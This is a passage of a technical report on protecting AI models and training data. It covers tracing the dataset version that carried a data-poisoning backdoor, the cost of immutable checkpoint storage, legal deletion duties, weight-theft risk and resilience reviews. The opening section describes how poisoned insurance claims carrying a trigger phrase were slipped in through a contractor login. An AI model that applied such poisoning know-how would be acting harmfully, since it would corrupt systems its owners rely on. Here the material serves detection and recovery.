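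Halving the range also gives the wrong answer if bad versions don't form an unbroken run. Suppose removing duplicate claims in week 19 happened to delete enough of the poison to disable the backdoor, and the attacker added more in week 22. Version 20 would then pass, and the search would move to later versions and settle on version 21 as the last clean one, although versions 17 and 18 were bad and version 21 still contains some of the poison. Testing a few extra versions on either side of the answer reduces this risk. Repeating a training run also helps, because two runs on the same data can give different results when the amount of poison is close to the minimum needed for the backdoor to work.

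#### From the bad version to the bad records

The insurer next compares versions 16 and 17. Ali and Cassioli's method for tables is a poor fit because it ties each hash to a row number. When they inserted one row into a 20-row table, the program flagged as many as 16 rows as changed. The insurer should instead hash the content of each claim, without its position, and list the hashes that appear in only one version.

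Suppose version 16 has 40,000 claims, and the comparison shows that version 17 has 1,200 new ones and 60 with altered labels. Staff can then review 1,260 claims instead of 41,200. They find that 250 of the new claims came through one contractor's login, and that all 250 contain the phrase and are labelled "approve".

The insurer can now remove from version 26 everything that came through that login. This keeps ten weeks of legitimate claims that the insurer would lose by returning to version 16, but it is riskier, since the attacker may have used a second login that nobody has found. A cautious insurer would start from version 16 and add back only the later claims that its staff have checked.

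#### Which models to restore

The insurer also has to find out which models it trained on version 17 or later. Registry metadata may record this, but an intruder may have edited the registry. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (*AIBoMGen*, 2026) built a training platform that hashes each job's data, settings and finished model and signs the record. Hashing and signing took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The platform runs only a few approved kinds of training, because a user who could run any code might falsify the record.

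Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, went further by linking such records into a chain from dataset to checkpoint to finished model. Their system slowed training by less than 8% in early tests and needs processors with special security features. With such a chain, the insurer could also find models built from a model trained on the bad data, even if they were not trained on that data directly.

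These records cannot show whether the data was good. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that a poisoned dataset in a valid format will pass their checks. But once the insurer knows that version 17 is bad, it can use the records to find its newest model trained on version 16 or earlier, restore that model from its locked backup, and confirm with the manifest that the files are intact.

#### What the search needs

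The locks must last longer than it takes to detect a problem. Version 16 is 70 days old when the auditor raises the alarm, so a 30-day lock would have expired long before. The insurer also needs the base model, code and settings from that time, because otherwise a difference between two runs could come from the software rather than the data.

Above all, the insurer needs a clue about what to look for, and in this example it had one only because an auditor spotted the phrase. Otherwise, all 26 versions would have passed every test. Sometimes the insurer can use the date of the breach instead of a trigger. If the contractor reports that someone stole its login in week 17, the insurer can restore version 16 without testing any model, and can identify the suspect claims by the login used to submit them.

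## What locked copies cost

The insurer in the last example could go back to week 16 because it had locked every weekly version of its data for 197 days. Long locks are cheap for some artifacts and very expensive for others. Storing a finished model with 70 billion weights costs about $3 a month in Amazon's standard cloud storage. While the same model is still in training, saving a copy every hour and locking each one for 77 days costs about $36,000 a month.

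### The size of one copy

A training checkpoint is much larger than the 140 gigabytes of a finished model with 70 billion 2-byte weights. *TierCheck* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, mixed-precision training, in which the chips compute with 2-byte weights but also keep a more precise 4-byte copy. The Adam optimizer's two running averages take another 4 bytes each:

2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per weight

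A full checkpoint of this model is therefore 980 gigabytes, seven times the size of the finished model. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio as a minimum, because a checkpoint also contains configuration files.

The industry group MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf benchmarks, uses similar checkpoint sizes in its storage test: 105 GB for a model with 8 billion weights, 912 GB for 70 billion, 5.29 TB for 405 billion and 15 TB for a trillion, or 13 to 15 bytes per weight. The 70-billion figure works out to almost exactly 14 bytes per weight if MLCommons counts in binary gigabytes, which are 7.4% larger than decimal ones. The benchmark generates these checkpoints itself, so their sizes are more a check on the arithmetic than a measurement of real training runs.

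The 14 bytes depend on the training method. *BitSparse* (2026) notes that the newer Muon optimizer keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. That would reduce the total to 10 bytes, or 700 GB. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) stored the optimizer's numbers in 8-bit form and cut checkpoint sizes by more than half. *BitSnap* (2025) reports compressing the weights 16-fold and the optimizer state 2-fold, which would reduce 980 GB to about 430 GB. Some of these savings come from rounding, so training resumed from such a copy may not continue exactly as it would have from the original.

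### From one copy to a steady volume

Suppose an owner makes a copy of size s every Δ days, locks it for R days and deletes it when the lock expires. At any time there are about R/Δ copies in storage, so the volume settles at:

V = s × R / Δ

With 980 GB copies and the 77-day lock from the earlier example, a weekly schedule keeps 11 copies in storage at a time, or about 11 TB. A daily schedule keeps 77 copies, or 75 TB, and an hourly one keeps 1,848, or about 1,800 TB. More frequent copies allow a slightly shorter lock, but shortening it to 71 days with daily copies saves only 6 TB. A training run shorter than the lock ends before storage reaches these totals. For example, a 54-day run with daily copies ends with 53 TB.

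Large training runs save checkpoints far more often than hourly, because one broken chip can stop the whole cluster. Meta recorded 419 failures in 54 days on the 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3. MLCommons's rule of thumb is to save about 20 checkpoints between expected failures, which for a cluster of that size means 155 a day, or one every 9.3 minutes. Locking all of them for 77 days would take 11,700 TB of storage even for the 70-billion-weight model. A checkpoint saved against crashes has almost no use once the next one is complete, so the backup program can lock only one a day or one a week.

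### Storage prices

S3 Standard, Amazon's ordinary storage class, costs $0.023 per gigabyte per month for the first 50 TB in Northern Virginia, according to Priyanka (2026), in *S3 cost calculator*. Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, lists $0.022 for the next 450 TB and $0.021 above that. Amazon's cheapest class, S3 Glacier Deep Archive, costs AWS customers $0.00099, about a twentieth as much, but files take hours to retrieve. The smaller provider Backblaze has charged $6.95 per terabyte since May 2026. At these list prices, 77-day locks on a 980 GB checkpoint cost the following per month:

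| Copies | Volume | S3 Standard | S3 Deep Archive | Backblaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 11 TB | $230 | $23 | $75 |
| Daily | 75 TB | $1,600 | $160 | $520 |
| Hourly | 1,800 TB | $36,000 | $3,900 | $12,600 |

The Deep Archive prices include a minimum charge. AWS bills every file in that class for at least 180 days, even if the customer deletes it sooner. A 77-day lock there therefore costs as much as a 180-day lock, and the 197-day lock costs only 9% more.

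Minimum storage periods can also make the class with the lowest monthly rate more expensive overall. Under Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, Archive storage costs about $0.0012 per gigabyte per month and Coldline $0.004, but Archive has a minimum of 365 days and Coldline 90. Daily checkpoints kept for 77 days would cost about $400 a month in Archive and $330 in Coldline.

Owners who lock files for years can't count on falling prices. AWS reports that its storage price has dropped by about 85% since 2006, but Backblaze raised its price by 16% in May. Companies that keep copies on their own hardware face larger rises. The storage maker NetApp raised prices for its hard-drive systems by up to 40% at the end of October, according to Kovar (2026) in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent*.

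#### Moving copies out of the cloud

Isolating backups can cost more than storing them. AWS doesn't charge for moving data to a separate backup account in the same region. Sending a daily 980 GB checkpoint to another US region, at $0.02 per gigabyte, adds about $550 a month. Sending it over the internet to a different provider adds about $2,400 a month, more than four times what Backblaze would charge to store the copies.

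Sending a weekly copy to the outside provider costs about $350 a month in transfer fees. An owner could therefore lock daily copies in a second AWS account and send one a week to that provider, in case an intruder or a billing dispute closes both AWS accounts. A company that trains on its own machines avoids most of this cost, because AWS doesn't charge for data uploaded from the internet.

### How long a restore takes

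A restore cannot run faster than the network link. For 100 TB over a link of 10 gigabits per second, the minimum is:

(100 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) / (10 × 10⁹ bits per second) = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

If other traffic leaves only 60% of the link free, the restore takes 37 hours. Checking 100 TB with one program that hashes file by file would take almost four days at the speed Dhekne measured for Modelstamp, so the owner should split the work across many machines. AWS can also compute the checksums inside S3 for $0.004 per gigabyte, or about $370 for the whole set.

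A single 980 GB checkpoint crosses the same link in 13 minutes. If it is in Deep Archive, the owner first has to wait up to 12 hours for Amazon to retrieve it, or up to 48 at the cheaper bulk rate, according to AWS (2019). The retrieval fee is about $18, or $2 in bulk, but the idle machines cost far more. If a company rents 1,000 graphics processors at $2 an hour each, a 12-hour wait costs $24,000, while Deep Archive saves it about $17,000 a year on daily checkpoints. The company can get most of the savings and avoid most of the delay by keeping the newest copy in S3 Standard, for $21 a month, and the older ones in Deep Archive. It would usually want the newest copy after an encryption attack. It would need an older one after tampering, but finding out which copy is clean would probably take longer than 12 hours anyway.

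Fees matter more for large restores. Storing 100 TB in Google's Archive class costs about $112 a month. Retrieving all of it and sending it over the internet costs about $15,000, roughly the price of 11 years of storage. This is still a small price for data that nobody can replace, but a company that practises full restores every quarter would pay about $60,000 a year. Practising inside Google's cloud, in the same location as the backup, avoids the transfer fee, which is about two thirds of the total.

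### Storing only what has changed

Backup software can reduce these volumes by deduplication, which stores identical blocks of data once and refers back to them. AWS charges for every retained version of an object, so the software has to deduplicate the data before uploading it.

Deduplication works well for finished weights, because 11 weekly copies of an unchanged file take up the space of one. It also suits training data that changes mostly through additions. *Backup for AI*, a guide by Simmonds and Burke for the backup-storage seller Object First, calls frequent full backups of petabyte-scale datasets impractical, and storage prices support this. Eleven full copies of a petabyte (1,000 TB) in S3 Standard cost about $216,000 a month. If 1% of the data changes each week, one full copy and 11 sets of changes cost about $22,000 a month.

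Training checkpoints are harder to shrink because nearly every weight changes a little from one to the next, which leaves few identical blocks. But the changes are small, so software can compare two checkpoints bit by bit and compress the difference. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports that for successive checkpoints of Amber, a model with 6.7 billion weights, the differences compressed to as little as 38% of their original size late in training. *ULPack* (2026) describes a method designed for such sequences that outperformed the best earlier compressor by up to 9% on average in pre-training, and by 30% in fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, where the updates are smaller.

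The saving is smaller for backups because the 38% applies to 2-byte weights, which make up a seventh of a full checkpoint. If the other 12 bytes per parameter did not shrink, a 980 GB checkpoint would still take 893 GB. Successive weekly copies also differ more than checkpoints saved minutes apart, so they would probably compress less well.

Differences also complicate the locks, because a difference is useless without the full copy it refers to. If an owner makes a full copy every week and stores differences on the other six days, the full copy needs an 83-day lock to outlast the last difference that depends on it. One damaged full copy also makes a week of backups useless. For weekly checkpoints at $23 a month in Deep Archive, the saving isn't worth this risk.

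### Mistaken locks

A mistake in a compliance-mode lock keeps costing money because nobody can shorten the lock. S3 lets the owner set a bucket's default retention period in days or years. If an administrator chooses 77 years instead of the planned 77 days, each 980 GB checkpoint will cost about $19,400 over the life of its lock at today's S3 Standard price. If daily copies continue for a month before anyone notices, the total is about $580,000.

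The only way to delete such files early is to close the AWS account. This is tolerable if the account holds only backups, since the owner can first copy the useful ones to a new account. Otherwise the owner can move the files to Deep Archive with their locks still in force, which reduces the bill to about $25,000. Neither paying to keep the files nor moving them helps if the law requires the owner to delete the data. AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode before turning on compliance mode.

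Frequent overwriting can also make locked storage expensive. Suppose an engineer mistakenly points a training program at the locked bucket, and the program saves its latest checkpoint there under the same name every 9.3 minutes. S3 keeps every version, even though the engineer sees what looks like one file. After one day the bucket holds 152 TB that nobody can delete for 77 days, at a cost of about $8,000.

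### What rebuilding costs

The alternative to restoring a model is training it again. Clark's estimate of $75,000 to $500,000 for a fine-tuned model covers cloud processors for several training runs and the engineers who design, manage and test them. The estimate comes from a security vendor, and Clark doesn't break it down by hours, wages or model size. Independent estimates for fine-tuned models are scarce.

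The estimate seems closer to the cost of building a model for the first time. Clark concedes that the hardware for one training run is relatively cheap, and that most of the expense comes from repeated experiments and labour. An owner who still has the code, settings and data already knows which experiment worked, and might need only one run. For example, a three-day run on 64 processors at $2 an hour each costs about $9,200. Two or three weeks of an engineer's time to run and test it might bring the total to $20,000.

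However, Clark's figure leaves out the income a company loses while its model is unavailable, which could be larger than the rebuilding cost. It also applies only if the training data survives. Otherwise, even $500,000 could be too low.

Training a large model from scratch costs far more. Running 16,000 chips for 54 days, the hardware figures for Llama 3, takes 20.7 million chip-hours. At the same $2 an hour, that is roughly $41 million before salaries or failed experiments. Meta published Llama 3's weights, so many copies exist, but a company with an unpublished model of that size has only the copies it keeps itself.

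### When a backup pays for itself

A backup pays for itself if the rebuilding cost it can be expected to avoid each year exceeds what the owner spends on it. Let C be the yearly cost of the backup, L the cost of rebuilding, and e the chance that the restore works when needed. The break-even probability of loss is:

p = C / (e × L)

Only losses that a locked copy can reverse count towards p, so it excludes theft and any poisoning that happened before the copy. For a finished 70-billion-weight model in S3 Standard, storage costs $36 a year. Labour costs more. Suppose an engineer spends two days a year checking the copy and practising a restore, at $750 a day, which raises C to $1,536. If the restore always works, the yearly probabilities at which the backup breaks even are:

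| Rebuilding cost | Storage only | Storage and labour |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.2% | 7.7% |
| $75,000 | 0.05% | 2% |
| $500,000 | 0.007% | 0.3% |

At Clark's lower figure, the backup pays for itself if the company would otherwise lose the model more than once in about 50 years. If half of restores fail, the break-even probability doubles. Failed restores are a realistic worry, because most of the Dutch ransomware victims with backups could not fully restore from them. That risk is also a reason not to save money by skipping the two days of labour.

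It is unclear whether the real probability is above 2%. The Dutch records and the vendors' surveys mostly describe organisations that had already been attacked, so they don't give the yearly chance of an attack, and none of them counts lost models. For a cheap model that its owner could retrain in a week, the backup may not be worth the labour. For most others it probably is, partly because the same labour covers many models. Clark points out that production systems often keep several fine-tuned models on shared storage, where ransomware such as ENCFORGE could encrypt them all in one attack. With ten models at $75,000 each and the same two days of labour, the break-even probability falls to about 0.25%. If a $500,000 loss would bankrupt a company, it also has reason to pay more than the average loss would justify, as people do for fire insurance.

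#### How often to copy a model in training

An attack on a model still in training destroys, on average, the work done in half the time between copies, or three and a half days with weekly copies and half a day with daily ones. A day of training on the rented cluster of 1,000 processors costs $48,000, so daily copies save $144,000 per attack. In S3 Standard, with 77-day locks, daily copies cost about $16,400 a year more than weekly ones. They save money overall if the yearly chance of losing the storage is above 11%, which seems high for a well-run company.

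The owner can store far fewer copies by giving the daily ones shorter locks. Only tampering requires a long lock, and an owner who restores a months-old copy to undo it loses little more if the copies are weekly instead of daily. If the owner locks daily copies for 14 days and every seventh copy for 77, storage holds 23 copies instead of 77. The extra cost over a purely weekly schedule falls to about $3,000 a year, and the break-even probability falls to 2%.

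Hourly copies are almost never worth locking for 77 days. Compared with daily copies, they save 11.5 hours of training per attack, worth $23,000 on this cluster, but cost another $413,000 a year. The company would have to lose its storage about 18 times a year to break even.

### Which artifacts to lock, and for how long

These costs favour long locks on small files that are hard to replace, and short locks or none on large files that soon go out of date:

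| Artifact | Lock | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights, with their tokenizer, configuration, code, evaluation data, registry records and manifest | At least 197 days, or as long as the model is in service | Storage costs a few dollars a month |
| Original training data and labels | At least 197 days, storing only changes after the first copy | Often impossible to collect again |
| Weekly training checkpoints | 77 days, or 180 in Deep Archive | Protect against slow discovery of tampering |
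| Daily training checkpoints | 14 days | Protect against encryption and deletion |
| Checkpoints saved every few minutes | None | Only needed until the next one is complete |
| Compressed models, processed data and vector indices | None, if their sources have locks | The owner can make them again |

The last row has exceptions. A large vector index may take days to rebuild, and a customer-service chatbot may be useless without it. In that case, locking each daily copy for 14 days is cheap. At S3 Standard prices, 14 full copies of a 100 GB index cost about $30 a month. Training data that contains personal information is the hardest case, because the owner may have to be able to delete the same files that are most expensive to replace.

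## Deletion duties and the theft risk of extra copies

A company that locks a file for 197 days cannot delete it during that time, even if a regulator or a court orders it to. The locked copy is also another copy that a thief could steal. Privacy law and security advice on theft therefore both give owners reasons to lock fewer copies, for shorter periods.

### Erasure requests in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds, such as that the organisation no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. The organisation can refuse under five exceptions, including a legal duty to keep the data and the defence of legal claims. An immutability lock that the organisation chose to put on its backups is not an exception. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual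 turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. For its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), 32 regulators examined how organisations handle erasure and received answers from 764 of them. The board calls backups an important protection against incidents such as ransomware, and accepts that changing or deleting data in them may be inadvisable. An organisation that leaves data in a backup should keep track of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, to any system it restores.

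Suppose a customer of the insurer from the earlier examples makes a valid request in week 20 to erase an old claim. Staff delete the claim from the live data and add its reference number to a list of erasures, but the locked weekly versions still contain it. When the insurer restores version 16 in week 26, the restore program first checks the files against their manifest. It then removes every claim on the list and writes a new manifest, because the old one no longer matches. The list also needs protection, because an intruder could remove entries to bring back erased data, or add entries to make the next restore discard thousands of legitimate claims.

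Regulators have not settled how long erased data may stay in a backup. Half of those that responded had concerns about backups, and many organisations had no specific procedure for them. Some organisations waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one, for example after a month. One regulator found that when organisations deleted data in stages over long periods, it was hard to tell whether they had avoided undue delay. The EDPB may issue guidance on what "undue delay" means for backups. Until it does, a 30-day lock is easier to defend than a 197-day one.

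Malta's regulator ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of a person who had asked for a quotation but never bought a policy. No law required the insurer to keep the data. The EDPB's summary of the order does not mention backups, so the board's general advice is the best guide to how such an insurer should handle its backups.

### US orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone further and ordered a company, Everalbum, to delete models. Everalbum ran a photo app called Ever and used its users' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to delete any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. Everalbum had to confirm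 each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

The order covers "any" such model, which includes backup copies even though it does not mention them. Everalbum could keep only what a government agency, law, court order or other legal obligation required, and had to describe each item it kept. A lock chosen to protect against ransomware would probably not qualify for this exception.

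If a company had locked a model for 197 days on the day before such an order, the copy would outlast the 90-day deadline for deleting models by 106 days. A 77-day lock would expire before that deadline, but photos under the same lock would outlast their 30-day deadline by 46 days. Closing the AWS account would not delete the photos in time either, because AWS keeps the contents for 90 days after closure.

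Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), a law firm's analysis, quotes FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter comparing the deletion order to taking back money earned through deceptive marketing. Her fellow commissioner Rohit Chopra called the order an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. Google had paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion in earlier privacy cases, and both had kept the algorithms they developed. The commissioners' reasoning is also the best argument for applying deletion orders to backups, because a company that kept a locked copy could restore the model later and still profit from the data.

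Companies may also have to delete models because of a supplier's conduct. In April 2026 the facial-recognition company Clarifai confirmed that it had deleted about three million photos from the dating site OkCupid, along with the models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that OkCupid had supplied the photos in 2014, in breach of its own privacy policy, and that nobody accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The FTC settled with OkCupid and Match Group. HaystackID's *FTC's OkCupid Action Reframes AI Training Data as a Consumer Protection Issue* describes the settlement as a ban on misrepresenting how they handle user data, with ten years of record-keeping and reports. A company in Clarifai's position needs records showing which models and backups contain a given supplier's data, and may need them 12 years later.

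### Destroying training files under a settlement

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay at least $1.5 billion and to destroy the downloaded files and "any copies that originate from the torrented copies" (those downloaded through file-sharing). Anthropic has 30 days from final judgment to delete all of these files and must certify the deletion in writing.

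The Anthropic copyright settlement does not name backups, but its wording on copies clearly includes them. It does not require Anthropic to delete any model. Anthropic stated that neither pirate dataset was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Andrews's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* describes the settlement as a warning to companies without a good system for tracking where their data comes from. Companies also need to know where their copies went to truthfully certify that none remain.

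A class settlement gives a company more warning than a regulator's order. In this settlement, class members had 60 days after receiving notice to object, and the 30-day destruction period starts only after the court's final judgment. A 77-day lock set when the parties signed would therefore expire in time if the company stopped making new locked copies, but a 197-day lock might not.

Both the settlement and the Everalbum order make exceptions for files the company has a legal duty to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. A locked copy is a good way to fulfil that duty. An S3 legal hold suits this better than a fixed retention period because nobody knows when a lawsuit will end.

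The 2024 guide by the NSA and its partners recommends immutable backup and "irretrievable deletion" in consecutive items. The second item calls for deleting models and cryptographic keys, without "retention or remnants", once a process that exposed them is complete. The agencies probably meant temporary working copies, such as decrypted weights left on a test server. If so, the two items are compatible, since an owner can keep one copy in an immutable backup and delete the rest. But the guide does not explain how to delete a model that is already in an immutable backup.

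### Fewer copies against theft

Security advice on theft also favours fewer copies. After interviewing 32 experts, the US research organisation RAND set out five levels of protection for the weights of the most capable models in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Level 2, which should stop most opportunistic professional attackers, requires the owner to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems and to prevent or search for unauthorised copies. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain* lists poorly monitored extra copies among the routes to theft that RAND identified.

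Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Employees can't make additional copies themselves, and at most 20 people can copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. The weights must not share machines with other organisations' data, and RAND rules out standard AWS in favour of a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. An ordinary S3 bucket therefore falls short of level 3, even with the strictest Object Lock settings.

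Backing up a finished model needs only one approval, but backing up daily checkpoints would need 365 a year unless the executives can approve the whole schedule at once. RAND's phrase "pre-approved number of copies" may allow this.

The best argument for RAND's advice is that theft, unlike deletion, cannot be undone. RAND points out that a thief needs little more than the weights and enough computing power to run them, and can then use the model without the owner's restrictions. If the model is dangerous, its theft may harm the public more than the owner.

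However, RAND considered only theft. It acknowledges that protecting a model's integrity and availability is important but leaves both outside the study, so its advice does not weigh the benefits of backups against the risk of theft. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, and a company with only one copy of such a model could lose it to a single intruder. Level 3 also includes something close to an immutable backup, a read-only, hashed "gold image" of the software that protects the weights, which the owner frequently compares with the software in use. RAND notes that owners could extend this method to protect the integrity of the whole system.

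#### How many locations to use

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that each storage location has a 2% chance per year of losing its copy to an attack and a 2% chance of having it stolen, and that all these events are independent:

| Locations | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that at least one copy is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 5.9% |

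The second location makes total loss 50 times less likely and roughly doubles the risk of theft. The third adds almost as much theft risk as the second but removes little risk of loss, because little remains. For secret weights, one well-isolated backup location is therefore usually better than several. Attacks on real systems are seldom fully independent, so the true benefit of the second location is smaller than the table shows.

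The risk of theft depends more on the number of storage locations than on the number of files, because an intruder who can read one checkpoint in a vault can probably read all 77. Theft matters less for a company that uses published weights, since anyone can already download them.

The owner can make a backup much harder to steal from than a production system, because nobody needs to read the backup routinely. The backup program's login should be able to add files but not read them. If this and other measures cut the backup's annual theft risk to 0.2%, adding the backup raises the total theft risk from 2% to only 2.2%.

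RAND suggests a stricter version of this for researchers, with one connection that only accepts data and another that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying 140 gigabytes of weights out of a backup vault would take 40 years. RAND warns that thieves may settle for a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, which would still take ten years. The owner would need a separate way to restore backups, such as carrying a disk out of the building with several people's approval. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* includes one-way data links in a design meant to protect the secrecy and integrity of weights at security level 5, the highest.

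#### What developers have disclosed

Developers have said little publicly about backup copies. RAND found in 2024 that their safety policies linked security to a model's capabilities but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. In a later report on protecting research insights, RAND speculates that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement by OpenAI that it shared unreleased weights only with Microsoft. That statement is three years old and does not limit how many copies either company makes. It is unclear whether leading developers count locked backups towards their limits on copies.

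### Shorter locks and separate storage

The simplest way to meet a deletion deadline is to make the lock no longer than the deadline. This reduces the time that the owner has to notice tampering. With weekly backups and ten days to restore, a 30-day lock covers a detection delay of at most:

30 − 7 − 10 = 13 days

A 90-day lock covers 73 days, just enough for the 70-day-old dataset version that the insurer needed in the earlier example.

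The owner can limit this loss by storing personal data separately. The insurer could replace each customer's name, address and policy number with a random reference, and lock the edited claims for 197 days. Backup copies of the table that links references to customers would be locked for 30 days. When a customer asks for erasure, staff delete the entry from the live table, and the last locked copy containing it expires within about a month.

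This works only if the edited claims no longer identify anyone. A description of a fire at a named bakery on a particular date still identifies someone, so the insurer would have to move such descriptions into the 30-day store as well, and they may be the most useful part of the training data. The EDPB reports that some organisations used basic pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) or partial masking instead of deleting data, and that this does not meet the GDPR's requirements.

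Separate storage also doesn't help if a model has already been trained on the data. An order like the one against Everalbum would require the company to delete the weights too, including the copies it keeps under a long retention lock.

### Destroying the key instead of the file

A third method leaves the locked file in place but makes it permanently unreadable. The insurer encrypts each claim with a separate key before backing it up, and stores the keys elsewhere. When a claim is due for deletion, staff destroy its key. The encrypted claim stays in the locked versions until they expire. The method also helps against theft, because someone who steals the backup needs the keys to read it.

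The insurer has to plan for this from the start. If it encrypts the whole dataset with one key, it cannot erase one customer's claim without losing all 40,000. Separate 32-byte keys for all 40,000 claims would take up only about 1.3 megabytes. A model needs only one key per version, because a deletion order would apply to the whole model.

The hard part is backing up the encryption keys. If the insurer puts them in immutable storage, it can't destroy them on demand, so it still can't delete the data they protect. If it keeps only one copy, a failed disk could make every backup unreadable. It therefore needs several copies of the keys, all of which authorised people can destroy.

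But anyone who can destroy the keys can also destroy the backup, so the lock protects the data only as well as the owner protects the keys. Google Cloud guards against this by blocking the destruction of any key that encrypts locked files, even when the owner has a legitimate reason to destroy it. An owner who wants to delete data on Google Cloud by destroying keys therefore has to encrypt the files before uploading them.

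#### Sharing control of the key

The owner can reduce this risk by dividing control of the key. A technique called secret sharing splits a key into n pieces, any k of which are enough to rebuild it. A thief needs k pieces. A saboteur has to destroy n − k + 1, which leaves one too few to rebuild the key. The two numbers always have the same sum:

k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

With five pieces and k = 3, a thief needs three pieces and a saboteur must destroy three. If the owner raises k to 4, a thief needs four, but a saboteur must destroy only two. For a fixed number of pieces, raising k therefore makes theft harder but sabotage easier. Increasing both k and the number of pieces can make both attacks harder, but more people then have to cooperate in every restore and every legitimate deletion. The people who hold the pieces also need separate logins that no single administrator can reset.

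On the day a deletion is due, the owner can disable the key, alert everyone who holds a piece of it, and wait 14 days before destroying it. The data becomes unusable immediately, and staff have two weeks to stop a deletion that an intruder started. The wait still fits within a 30-day deadline.

Even in a well-run scheme, destroying the key does not affect decrypted copies, such as those left over from a restore test. It also relies on the encryption remaining secure for as long as anyone keeps the file. In their 2025 guide, the NSA and its partners describe the common AES-256 method as resistant to attack by quantum computers, so the risk of the encryption being broken is a minor concern for a 197-day lock. The owner also cannot prove that no copy of the key survives, though ordinary deletion has the same problem with copies of the file.

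#### Whether regulators accept it

European and US regulators have not clearly accepted key destruction as a way to delete data from a locked backup. The EDPB does not mention it when discussing backups, though it lists as good practice some organisations' approach of replacing personal data in backups with random characters. Encrypted data without its key also looks random, but anyone who found a copy of the key could recover the original information. Supporters of key destruction can argue that data nobody can decrypt no longer relates to an identifiable person, which is the GDPR's test for anonymous data. The EDPB is preparing guidelines on anonymisation that may help settle the question.

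The Everalbum order requires the company to "delete or destroy" its models but does not define either word. The Anthropic settlement is probably harder to satisfy this way, because it requires destroying the files themselves and all copies made from them.

The clearest official support for deleting encrypted data by destroying its key comes from the NSA and its partner security agencies, which list this "cryptographic erase" among the secure ways to delete AI data. However, their advice covers drives that an organisation is about to reuse or retire. It does not address cloud backups that will keep the encrypted data for months, or whether destroying the key satisfies privacy law. A company facing a deletion order should therefore get the regulator's or court's agreement before relying on this method, especially if an executive has to swear that the data is gone.

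## How resilience reviews assess the protection

A resilience review examines whether an organisation could keep working through an attack or failure and recover afterwards. For a company with AI models, the reviewer mainly wants to know whether it could restore a trustworthy model after an intruder takes over its ordinary systems. The company's confidence is weak evidence, since only 28% of the ransomware victims in Veeam's survey fully recovered their data.

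### Who conducts a review

The cheapest review is one that the organisation carries out itself, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offers a questionnaire for this. NTIA's *Ransomware Readiness Assessment*, a US government listing, describes it as a self-assessment based on a tiered set of practices. Data backup comes first among the questionnaire's ten subjects, according to Connors's *CISA Releases Ransomware Readiness Assessment for Businesses*. An organisation's staff know its systems best, but they are assessing their own work and may not think to question it.

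An auditor from another department or an outside firm can demand proof that the protection works. Criteria from TrustedSec, a security consultancy, include whether a company can restore its critical systems at full scale in an acceptable time, and whether secondary staff could carry out a full recovery. The second criterion is easy to overlook when one engineer built the backup system and has always maintained it.

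Cyber insurers usually send applicants a questionnaire, which often includes questions about backups. Insurers seldom inspect applicants' systems, so they depend on honest answers. If a company answers wrongly, the insurer may dispute its claim.

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. The framework uses the term "super intelligence", following an executive order earlier that autumn. The OCC (2026) tells examiners to consider whether a bank can recover from failures of its AI systems, and what evidence it has that its controls still work. It suggests judging a system by the harm it could do rather than by its sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By the same reasoning,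 a reviewer with time for one restore test should choose the model whose loss would do the most damage, even if that model is small.

The framework is advice to examiners. It sets no enforceable requirements for banks, which "may" document and test their recovery arrangements for more consequential systems, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

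### What the main texts ask about backups

Reviewers often start from the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under item PR.DS-11, organisations should create, protect, maintain and test backups of their data. During recovery, they should verify a backup's integrity before restoring from it (RC.RP-03) and verify the restored systems before declaring that operations are back to normal (RC.RP-05). All three items apply to model weights as to any other data, but none mentions AI or immutable storage.

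#### NIST's draft for AI

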